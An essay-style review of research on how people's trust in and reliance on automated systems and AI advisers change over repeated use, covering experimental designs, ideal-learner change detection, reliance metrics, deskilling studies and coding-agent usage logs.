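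### Relying on a system without trusting it

Even if trust affects reliance, other influences can be much stronger. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four jobs at once in a simulator: tracking a moving target, managing resources, monitoring the state of a system and handling communications. The aviators could turn on automation for each job whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. They did four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with 90%, and filled in the 12-item trust questionnaire after each trial.

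Neither the aviators' trust scores nor the automation's reliability predicted how long they kept it on. They turned it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. The first two jobs need continuous attention, which makes them natural ones to hand over. The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

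With so few people, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. For comparison, a simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. They also matched each questionnaire with the trial that had just ended, so their analysis doesn't show whether an aviator who came to distrust the automation used it less in the next trial. The aviators may also have been right to treat the two reliability levels alike. If automation that is 70% reliable already outperforms an overloaded pilot, raising its reliability to 90% gives the pilot no new reason to turn it on.

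Self-doubt can have the same effect as workload. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them sided with it on the last question, which they felt unsure about. A person who has little idea of the answer may be swayed by an argument even if they doubt its source.

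People sometimes rely on a system they distrust because nothing else is available. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI models as prone to made-up facts and bad at mathematics, but said they used them heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Students also found it socially easier to ask an AI model than a human expert. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it shows what students said about their reliance, not how often they accepted wrong answers.

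Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Trust Even Matter?* that people's circumstances and curiosity could outweigh their reported trust when they decided whether to use an autonomous vehicle. For example, a sceptic might take one ride out of curiosity and never take another.

### What ratings can reveal that behaviour doesn't

Suppose two nurses each act on 90% of a monitoring system's alerts. One trusts the system and acts at once, while the other distrusts it and spends two minutes checking each alert first. Over a shift with 30 alerts, the second nurse spends an hour on checks. Their reliance scores are identical, but asking them how much they trust the system would probably reveal the difference.

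In the three eye-movement studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less. The average correlation was −0.31, which is modest but stronger than the link between trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people who examined the evidence behind an AI system's advice tended to trust the system less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Low trust may therefore appear first as extra checking, well before people reject more advice. Patton adds that having to depend on a distrusted system can be stressful, and that the extra monitoring can take attention away from other tasks.

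Ratings may also indicate what people would do if they had a choice. In the first study of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed well or badly, then said how much they trusted it and whether they would follow its recommendations. Models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor. In a second study, the descriptions varied the system's integrity instead of its performance. Adding trust to the models raised the variation explained from between 30% and 55% to more than 70%.

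The method could explain much of that strong link. People answered both sets of questions one after the other, on similar seven-point scales, about a system they had never used. Saying they would follow its advice is also much closer to saying they trust it than to following the advice with something at stake.

Intentions matter most when people's options are about to change. The participants in the colour experiments couldn't replace the aid or switch it off, and the students had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. If a human tutor became available at that hour, the students' low trust might start to predict their behaviour. Researchers could test this by recording trust and reliance while people have only one system, then offering an alternative and seeing who switches. If people with low trust ratings switched first, including those who had been accepting most of the advice, the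 ratings would have predicted something that their earlier reliance had not.

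## What repeated responses can and cannot prove about adaptation

Suppose an aid gets worse and its users keep following it for another 20 trials. They may have missed the decline, or 20 trials may have been too few for anyone to recognise it. If they start to follow the aid less, they may have noticed the decline, but they may also have become better at the task, or tired. Adaptation is a change in reliance caused by evidence that the system has changed. A series of responses shows the change in reliance but not its cause, so researchers have to rule out the other explanations through experimental design and analysis.

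### How quickly could anyone notice?

Even an ideal learner needs time to recognise a change. Take a learner who gets feedback after every trial and wants to know whether an aid has fallen from 95% reliability to 55%. An error is nine times as likely from the worse aid (0.45 ÷ 0.05), and a correct answer is 0.58 times as likely (0.55 ÷ 0.95). The learner multiplies these ratios together as the outcomes come in. Their logarithms add up, so the average evidence per trial after a fall from reliability p to reliability q is:

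q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

For the fall from 95% to 55%, this is 0.55 × (−0.55) + 0.45 × 2.20, or about 0.69. Evidence of ten to one has a logarithm of 2.30, so it takes about 2.30 ÷ 0.69 = 3.3 trials on average. The same calculation gives very different times for other changes:

| Change in reliability | Average evidence per trial | Trials to ten-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|
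| 95% to 55% | 0.688 | 3 |
| 55% to 95% | 0.409 | 6 |
| 90% to 75% | 0.092 | 25 |
| 75% to 60% | 0.054 | 43 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.020 | 114 |

The times in the table are slightly too short because evidence builds up in steps, one trial at a time. After a fall from 95% to 55%, one error gives odds of only nine to one in favour of a change, so the learner always needs a second error, and the average wait is about five trials. Chance matters more when the change is small. Forty-three trials after a fall from 75% to 60%, about one ideal learner in eight would have seen so few errors that the evidence still favoured no change.

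Real users also know less than this learner, who knows both reliabilities and when the change might have happened. Even with ten-to-one evidence, someone who initially saw a 2% chance that the aid's reliability had fallen from 75% to 60% would raise that estimate to only 17%. Reaching even odds would take about 72 trials on average.

If a system's reliability falls from 75% to 60% and the experiment continues for only 40 more trials, a researcher can't tell people who fail to adapt from people who are sensibly waiting for more evidence. A minimum of 100 trials after the change would be safer, as would a larger change. In the colour-judgement experiments, reliability changed by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Even with feedback, an ideal learner would usually not have had ten-to-one evidence of the rise from 50% to 60% before the next rise began, although the whole rise from 50% to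 100% would have been obvious.

The table also shows that a recovery from 55% to 95% takes longer to recognise than a fall from 95% to 55%, so a slow return to an aid isn't by itself a sign of bias.

Detecting a change in an aid's accuracy can take far more trials without feedback. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, an ideal learner who sees every outcome needs about 5 trials to detect the drop. A learner who is right 70% of the time and sees only whether the aid agrees with them needs about 43.

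The best remedy is to give an ideal learner the same sequence of outcomes each participant saw and compare the two delays. *Humans adapt their anticipatory eye movements to the volatility of visual motion* reports this kind of comparison for 12 people who watched a target move left or right. The probability of each direction changed without warning, and the researchers measured how people's eyes began to move before the target did. After a change, their eye movements showed a delay similar to that of a Bayesian model that detects change points. Comparing people only with the true probabilities would have made all of that delay look like human error.

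### When the disagreements change

A change in an aid's reliability also changes which decisions people face. In a task with two possible answers, a person and an aid disagree whenever exactly one of them is right.

For a person who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the aid's, 100 trials with a good aid and 100 with a bad one look like this:

| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 50% of the time |
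|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, aid right | 27 | 15 |
| Person right, aid wrong | 7 | 35 |
| Disagreements | 34 | 50 |
| Share of disagreements in which the aid is right | 79% | 30% |

This can change the switch fraction by itself, because people tend to give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose this person gives up 60% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones, whichever aid disagrees with them. Their switch fraction would be 52% with the good aid and 32% with the bad one.

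He and colleagues also report accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer is right. For the person in the example, it rises from 64% to 74% when the aid gets worse, because they now start with the right answer in most disagreements. This rise could be mistaken for an improvement in how they handle disagreements.

RAIR and RSR avoid this problem because RAIR covers only disagreements where the aid is right, and RSR only those where the person is right. In the example, RAIR stays at 60% and RSR at 80%. But the formulas, reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), show that each measure may rest on very few trials. In a phase of 40 trials with the good aid, a person would have about 11 trials for RAIR but only three for RSR. About one person in 18 would have no trials for RSR, leaving it undefined.

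*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) deals with a similar case, in which a participant's first answers all match the AI's. It sets both measures to 50% for that person, to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. This keeps the person in the analysis, but if researchers compared phases this way, the assigned values would be more common for RSR in the good phase, which could itself create a difference between phases. A statistical model that combines everyone's trials, and gives less weight to people with few relevant ones, doesn't need assigned values.

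RAIR can also change because the cases it counts become easier or harder. Suppose a person makes 10 errors on easy cases and 20 on hard ones. When the aid disagrees, they give up their wrong answer 90% of the time on the easy cases and 45% of the time on the hard ones. If the aid is right on all 30, RAIR is 60%. If the aid then gets worse and is right on only the 10 easy cases and 5 of the hard ones, RAIR rises to 75%, although the person responds to each kind of case as before.

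This concern is realistic because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Its figures imply that people working alone were right on about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but only 57% of those it got wrong. People and AI disagreed on about a third of cases, compared with the roughly 40% we would expect if their errors were independent.

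Researchers who script the advice can prevent much of this distortion. They can plant matched cases in every phase, with the same difficulty and the same mix of right and wrong advice, and compare RAIR and RSR on those cases alone. These cases make the phases slightly more alike in reliability, so researchers shouldn't use too many.

### Estimates that don't move

When researchers ask people to estimate a system's reliability after every trial, people often repeat their previous estimate. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant and gave such estimates. From one estimate to the next, the number stayed the same 67.3% of the time and changed by less than five points, or not at all, 76.4% of the time.

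The slope that compares people's changes with a Bayesian learner's rises step by step as more of the unchanged estimates drop out:

| Estimates included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All that the researchers could classify | 0.494 |
| Without sequences best described by no updating | 0.682 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only estimates that changed | 0.949 |

Biswas and colleagues then analysed the data in two stages. They first predicted whether an estimate changed at all, and found that surprising outcomes made a change more likely. For someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time, an error is 90 points away from that belief and a success is only 10 points away. In their model, that difference roughly triples the odds of a change. The second stage covered only the 2,352 estimates that changed. These tended to move towards the latest outcome, and moved further when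 that outcome was further from the person's belief.

The 0.949 slope still isn't a learning rate, because whether an estimate changes is part of what the researchers were trying to explain. Suppose a run of errors should lower a Bayesian learner's estimate by 4 points after each trial. (In reality, the steps would gradually shrink.) Two people could give the same answers for different reasons:

- Ana's belief falls by 2 points after every error, but she moves the slider only once it is 4 points out.
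- Ben ignores every other error and lowers his belief by the full 4 points after the rest.

Ana and Ben both report changes of 0, 4, 0 and 4 points, so a researcher cannot tell from their estimates that they learn differently. For each of them, the slope is 0.5 across all estimates and 1 across only those that changed. The slope of 1 correctly describes how Ben learns when he pays attention, but it is twice Ana's true rate, because she learns at half speed all the time.

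People often don't change their answers, but this doesn't show whether their beliefs have changed. Biswas and colleagues mention that rounding, fatigue or changes too small to report could also explain an unchanged answer. Measured traits such as AI literacy and trust in automation didn't predict whose estimates would stay the same.

The response scale can also discourage people from changing their estimates. Forsgren and colleagues found this when they varied the effort of moving the slider in their task with coloured rings. In the more laborious version, the slider stayed where people had left it and the cursor was already over the "Next" button, so repeating an estimate took one click, while changing it meant moving to the slider, dragging it and returning to the button. A default position can also make the first estimate ambiguous, since a slider left at 50% could mean an even chance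 or no answer.

One remedy is to start the slider at a random position each time. *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate* reports that this made the correlation between how far people moved the slider and the probability they reported fall from nearly 1 to 0.55. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes a slider whose marker also stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse.

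These designs make it harder to leave an old answer in place, but they can also record a change when someone's belief has stayed the same. For example, a person may put the slider at 71 on one trial and 68 on the next without having learned anything. Researchers could measure this noise by sometimes asking for the estimate twice with no new outcome in between. They would then count changes after an outcome as learning only to the extent that they exceed this noise.

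### Smooth averages of sudden changes

Averages can make sudden changes in reliance look gradual, just as they can with estimates. Suppose ten people each follow an aid whenever it disagrees with them, until they decide it has got worse, and then never follow it again. They decide this on trials 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 26 and 41 after the change. The table compares the share still following the aid with a curve that falls by 7% of its current value on every trial.

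| Trials since the change | Share still following | Gradual curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 20% | 23% |
| 30 | 10% | 11% |

Average reliance falls by about 7% per trial because people reduce their reliance at different times, not because each person does so gradually. A warning about the aid would therefore help the slowest people a lot and the fastest hardly at all. If each person changed gradually, a warning might help everyone a little.

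Psychologists have long known about this problem. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a warning by the psychologist William Estes that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined the problem using 25,280 records of people practising cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Averages of such records typically follow one smooth curve, but several joined curves fitted the individual records significantly better, even after allowing for the extra complexity. At each join, performance typically dipped briefly before rising above its earlier level. These people were practising a skill rather than deciding whether to rely on an aid, but averaging works the same way in both cases.

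Averages can also hide the effect of a break. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* shows a smooth, S-shaped average curve for 20 subjects that hid what happened between sessions.

Researchers can try to address this by looking at individuals, for example by lining up the records at the trial where each person's behaviour changed most. But this alignment can make gradual learners look sudden, because anyone's record contains some larger drops by chance, and lining up the largest ones produces a step in the average. Researchers should therefore simulate people who learn gradually, align their records in the same way, and check whether the real step is larger than the simulated one.

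### Practice, fatigue and the wrong comparison

People's ability can change during an experiment. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time throughout, while practice raises a person's accuracy from 60% to 75%. The aid is right in 73% of their disagreements at first but only 57% later. The person has good reason to follow the aid less often, although the aid hasn't changed. Fatigue can have the opposite effect, which could hide a person's response to an aid that is getting worse.

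A control group whose aid has constant reliability helps to separate adaptation from practice, fatigue and boredom. Suppose the switch fraction falls from 50% to 35% in a group whose aid gets worse, and from 50% to 42% in the control group. Practice, fatigue and boredom are likely to affect both groups, so only the difference of 7 points is evidence of a response to the decline in reliability. Even that estimate may be too high, because the worse aid also produces a different mix of disagreements.

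A second control group can solve that problem. If one group's aid falls from 90% to 60% accuracy and another's is 60% accurate from the start, both groups face the same kinds of disagreement in the last phase, so any difference between them then reflects their earlier experience. The first ship experiment similarly compared two groups that both ended with an aid that was right 75% of the time.

Unaided trials measure changes in people's ability more directly. An experimenter could withhold advice on every eighth case and track how often people are right without it. Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice serves much the same purpose, but they may put less effort into that answer if they know they can revise it.

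Differences between cases are easier to control. If the cases after the shift are harder, people may rely on the aid more because they feel less sure of themselves. Half the participants should therefore see set A before the shift and set B after it, and the other half should see the sets in the reverse order.

Counterbalancing the order of conditions helps too, but it can't separate the effects of two things that always occur together. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each task came first, second and third equally often, so practice couldn't favour one task. But each task was always paired with the same level of AI accuracy. If people learned differently in the grammar task, the cause could be the AI's low accuracy or something about grammar. Varying which accuracy level goes with which task from person to person would separate the two effects, and each person could still experience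 all three levels.

Counterbalancing also doesn't stop people from carrying beliefs from one task to the next. An average over all the orders would mix people who had just seen the AI do a task well with people who had just seen it do one badly, so researchers also need to analyse each order separately.

Frequent ratings may also influence reliance. Participants in the same experiment answered six questions before each task and four after each of the 30 trials, a total of 138, excluding the longer questionnaires. They changed 36% to 37% of their estimates in the first three trials of a task and roughly 29% to 33% in later trials. They may have tired of answering or had less left to learn. As with questions about trust, a comparison group that gives no ratings would show whether the ratings affect reliance.

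Dropout can produce a trend even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 60 people switch to the aid's answer in 60% of disagreements and 40 people do so in 20%, for an average of 44%. If half of the second group quits when the aid gets worse, the average rises to 50%. Reliance seems to have risen after the aid got worse, but each remaining person behaves as before. Comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour avoids this mistake. But researchers still can't tell how those who left would have responded, so they should also report how many people left each group and how much they had relied on the aid before leaving.

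Finally, repeated answers from one person aren't independent. If 100 people make 40 decisions each, the study has 4,000 decisions, but they provide much less information than one decision from each of 4,000 people would. If any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to 4,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 455 independent decisions, for estimating average reliance. An analysis that ignores this can make a chance difference between groups look real.

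Statistical models can allow for differences between people by giving each person their own starting level and rate of change. The belief reanalysis used a simpler method for its slopes, repeatedly drawing whole participants at random to see how much the result varied. Neither method fully accounts for habit, where making a choice once makes it more likely next time. A model of individual trials can include the previous choice, as Lee and Moray's did.

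### Too much reliance or poor judgement?

A real change in reliance may not improve decisions, because someone can follow an AI about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a way to separate errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in when they follow it. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's and the AI's recommendations, then chooses the one more likely to be right.

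Suppose a doctor and an AI read 100 scans. They agree on 60 and get 50 of those right. They disagree on 20 sharp scans, where the AI is right on 18, and on 20 blurred ones, where it is right on 6. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones. The table also includes two doctors who start with the same answers but use the AI's advice differently.

| | Follows AI on sharp scans | Follows AI on blurred scans | Scans right |
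|---|---|---|---|
| Always the doctor's own answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 66 |
| Always the AI's answer | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 74 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82 |
| Dr Adams | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Dr Baker | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74 |

Dr Adams follows the AI in half of all disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but doesn't distinguish sharp scans from blurred ones. Dr Baker follows it only on sharp scans, but not often enough.

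Guo and colleagues separate the two losses by calculating the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does. The *reliance loss* is the ideal score minus this score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is this score minus the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Dr Adams's loss of 12 scans is all discrimination loss, while Dr Baker's loss of eight is all reliance loss.

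Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources over using the better one alone. Here that gain is 82 − 74, or eight scans, so Dr Adams has a discrimination loss of 1.5 and Dr Baker has a reliance loss of 1. General advice to trust the AI more might help Dr Baker, but Dr Adams needs to learn which scans the AI reads well.

This changes how we should interpret some earlier experiments, including one in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

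In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also using people's answers, so participants in this design had almost no chance to outperform the AI. In a third, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered alone before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice from the start.

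Researchers using this method must work out what the ideal decision-maker could have learned from each case, which is difficult when every case is different. Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower limits on the ideal score in such experiments. Their main results use the upper limit, which is calculated as if someone could have predicted chance patterns in the data, so they may exaggerate the discrimination loss. They report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

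Signal detection theory offers a simpler check. It separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Berger and colleagues apply it to the shares of right advice (RAIR) and wrong advice (1 − RSR) that people adopt when they disagree with the advice. Suppose that after an aid gets worse, a person's RAIR falls from 80% to 40% and their RSR rises from 40% to 80%, so they adopt 20% of wrong advice instead of 60%. By the standard formula, they can tell right advice from wrong equally well in both phases. They have only become more reluctant to take advice, which may be a sensible response to a worse aid.

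Both methods require analyzing the phases separately. In the earlier example, the aid is right 90% of the time in the good phase and 50% in the bad phase. A person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it on 84 trials across the two phases, and the aid is right on 42 of them. A pooled analysis would make always following the aid and never following it look equally good, since each gives 42 right answers on those trials. Following the aid in every disagreement in the good phase and in none in the bad phase would give 62.

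Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right, even just after an unannounced shift. No real user could match its score then, because they would have to know about the decline before seeing any sign of it. Part of any reliance loss just after a shift therefore comes from the unavoidable delay in noticing it. A fairer comparison would give the ideal decision-maker only the outcomes that the participant had seen so far.

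## From one session to months of use

Most repeated-trial experiments fit into a single sitting. The Dalhousie researchers, for example, collected 300 colour judgements from each person. By comparison, Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

An hour of rapid trials can stand in for months of use only if people respond mainly to the number of outcomes they have seen. In ordinary use, people go for stretches without using the system, choose when to consult it and may have a lot to lose. Over time, they get better or worse at the task, and some stop using the system.

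### Gaps, choice and stakes

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched a housing website in three sessions within a week. In each search, only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, and finding it earned a bonus of £0.25. Participants could check the houses themselves or ask an automated system for a suggestion, which was right or wrong depending on the group and session. They rated their trust after each session, and these ratings changed slowly. First impressions strongly influenced trust, but it recovered when consistently accurate sessions followed a bad first one.

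Each session had two searches, so participants did six all week. Students in the ship experiments saw six outcomes within minutes. Trust therefore changed slowly per day, but not necessarily per outcome. Researchers could test whether time or the number of outcomes matters by having one group do all six searches in an afternoon and another do them over a week.

Being able to ignore the system also changes what people learn about it. Suppose an AI model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and half of a person's questions are hard. If the model advises on everything, as in most experiments, the person sees it succeed 77.5% of the time. If they ask only when a hard question leaves them stuck, they see it succeed 60% of the time. Someone who assumes that rate holds for every question will greatly underestimate the model on the easy ones.

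The stakes also differ. Participants in the housing study lost 25 pence if they accepted a bad suggestion, whereas the patients in Lin's insulin data could have made themselves ill. People with that much at stake may check advice more carefully, so low-stakes experiments could overstate how readily they would accept it.

### When practice makes help unnecessary

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies at Google DeepMind in which online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. In the first wave, 475 raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time.

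The second wave tested different kinds of help. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and quotations it had found, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

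By the third wave, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer clearly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than those working alone. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. All the waves drew on the same pool of raters, but participation was optional, so better raters may also have been more likely to return.

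As people get better at a task, the right level of reliance on an automated system falls, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a rater adopts an AI's verdict in 30% of disagreements, equally often whether their own answer is right or wrong, and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the rater alone is right 70% of the time, this habit raises the rater's accuracy by 1.5 points. If the rater improves to 80% with practice, the same habit lowers it by 1.5 points. The rater now relies on the AI too much, although their switch fraction is still 30%.

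### When help takes the place of practice

AI assistance can also keep people from developing a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning for three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% solved and 11% skipped among people who had worked alone.

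Those gaps may be overestimates because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, used a pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points (71% versus 77%). The gap in problems skipped shrank to 3 points (10% versus 7%), which could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

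How people used the assistant seemed to affect their results. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people who cared less about the task may have been more likely to ask for answers. Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, so skipping a problem didn't reduce their pay. People might persist longer at work or before an exam.

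Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid participants for correct answers. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option to buy hints from a simulated AI, and then alone again. The 75 people who never bought a hint went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute. But some of them had the option to buy hints and chose not to, which may be a sign of ability or interest.

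The randomly assigned groups are a fairer comparison. Speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute among people with no AI, 1.66 among those offered expensive hints and 1.32 among those offered cheap ones. This fits the idea that easy help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the no-AI and cheap-hint groups was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Wu and colleagues also found that hint buyers performed better with the AI than they would without it.

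These results are compatible with the improvement at Google DeepMind, because someone can improve while using an AI and still improve less than they would have without it. Jain and colleagues compared raters with an earlier wave, while Liu and colleagues compared AI users with people who had practised alone for the same length of time.

A loss of skill can even look like better reliance. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time, and a doctor who uses it for a year slips from 80% accuracy to 65%. The doctor should usually ignore the aid at first, but usually follow it by the end. If they follow it increasingly often, a study of appropriate reliance could record an improvement even though they have become worse at diagnosis. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that longitudinal studies have focused on whether people rely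 on AI appropriately, not on whether they can still reason without it.

Weaker understanding can also make later work on the same project harder. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which computer science students wrote a program with AI help and then had to extend it. Students who used a coding agent were more productive at first, but they understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend.

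### From two weeks to several years

Patricia Kahr and her colleagues have studied reliance over several lengths of time. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), they had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. People trusted an accurate model more than an inaccurate one. With the accurate model, their trust ratings rose over the cases, and their reliance on its advice did not decline.

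Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, temporarily making them rely on the AI too much or too little. People also became more tolerant of its errors as they got to know it, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate.

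For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They had come to trust the system even though they could point to its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve it made it harder to understand and control, which disrupted that trust. Incompatible updates cause a similar problem, since what users learned about the old model may not apply to a better one.

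The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject the most efficient schedule because it would give a tired driver another late shift. RAIR would count this as a failure to follow good advice, even though the planner had a good reason. An experiment with one correct answer per trial can't account for such reasons. Interviews can uncover these reasons, but they depend on people's memories of several years of use and can't show how often someone accepted the system's advice.

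*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) falls between these extremes. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing relationships with an AI chatbot. Some chatbots used information about the participant from a survey or from earlier conversations, and others didn't. Participants rated the chatbot's competence about 0.14 points higher with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They also became more willing to take its advice. Yet they rated its responses as no more appropriate on the last day than on the first.

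Participants had no correct answers to compare with the advice, so the rise in perceived competence may reflect familiarity more than evidence. Dropout is unlikely to explain the rise, because only 108 of the 1,107 participants left before the end. Ratings among those who stayed rose by about 0.56 points from the first session to the fifth. To cancel that out, the people who left would have had to lower their ratings by about five points on average, which is far outside the usual variation in a person's ratings. But the researchers paid people to return each day, and a chatbot that depends on voluntary use could lose many more of the users who doubt it.

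Longer use can also make the usual measures of reliance less informative. In an experiment reported in *The Confidence Equation*, an article in the Journal of Management Studies, people made credit estimates in 30 rounds over three sessions, and their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's as they gained experience. Suppose someone first estimates 50, sees the AI's estimate of 70 and answers 60. Two sessions later, on a similar case, they start at 62, see 70 and answer 66. Weight on advice is 0.5 both times, but the AI may now account for 16 points of the final answer instead of 10. The measure leaves out what people absorbed from the AI before seeing its latest advice.

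### Experienced users of coding agents

Usage logs can cover far more encounters than an experiment. People who use Claude Code can approve each action or let it act without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, as The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

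Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because someone who has approved every action in advance has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one. People also correct the agent after it has finished, so a low interruption rate doesn't mean that they accept most of its work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts.

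The rise in automatic approval may also reflect who keeps using the product. If cautious users are more likely to quit, the average rises even if nobody changes their behavior. Even if researchers compared each person's early and later sessions, a change might not come from learning how reliable the agent is. The model may have improved, or the person may have moved on to different tasks or discovered the automatic approval setting and left it on. The developer can also change the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would no longer ask for approval of each action, so approval rates before and after the change measure different things.

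### Do people build trust step by step?

Most models of dynamic reliance assume that people adjust their use of a system as they learn from its successes and failures. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, argue that this doesn't describe how people use chatbots. They used video diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used a chatbot every day.

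Many participants felt that AI had made them more capable, for example by helping them write better emails or understand a child's diagnosis. Their enthusiasm often rose early, before they had seen much of its performance, and lasted through serious errors. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors and learned ten hours before the meeting that it had failed. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received false investment information said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

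Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh what they gain in agency, the ability to shape their own lives, against what an error might cost. A simple version of that rule is to use the system when

chance of success × gain > chance of error × cost

If someone gains 10 points from a good answer and loses 5 from a bad one, the chatbot is worth using as long as it is right more than a third of the time. A decline in reliability from 90% to 60% would give them no reason to stop. If they instead lost 90 points from a bad answer, they should stop as soon as reliability fell below 90%. Reliability still matters under this rule, but a user who gains a lot from good answers and loses little from bad ones can ignore large changes in it.

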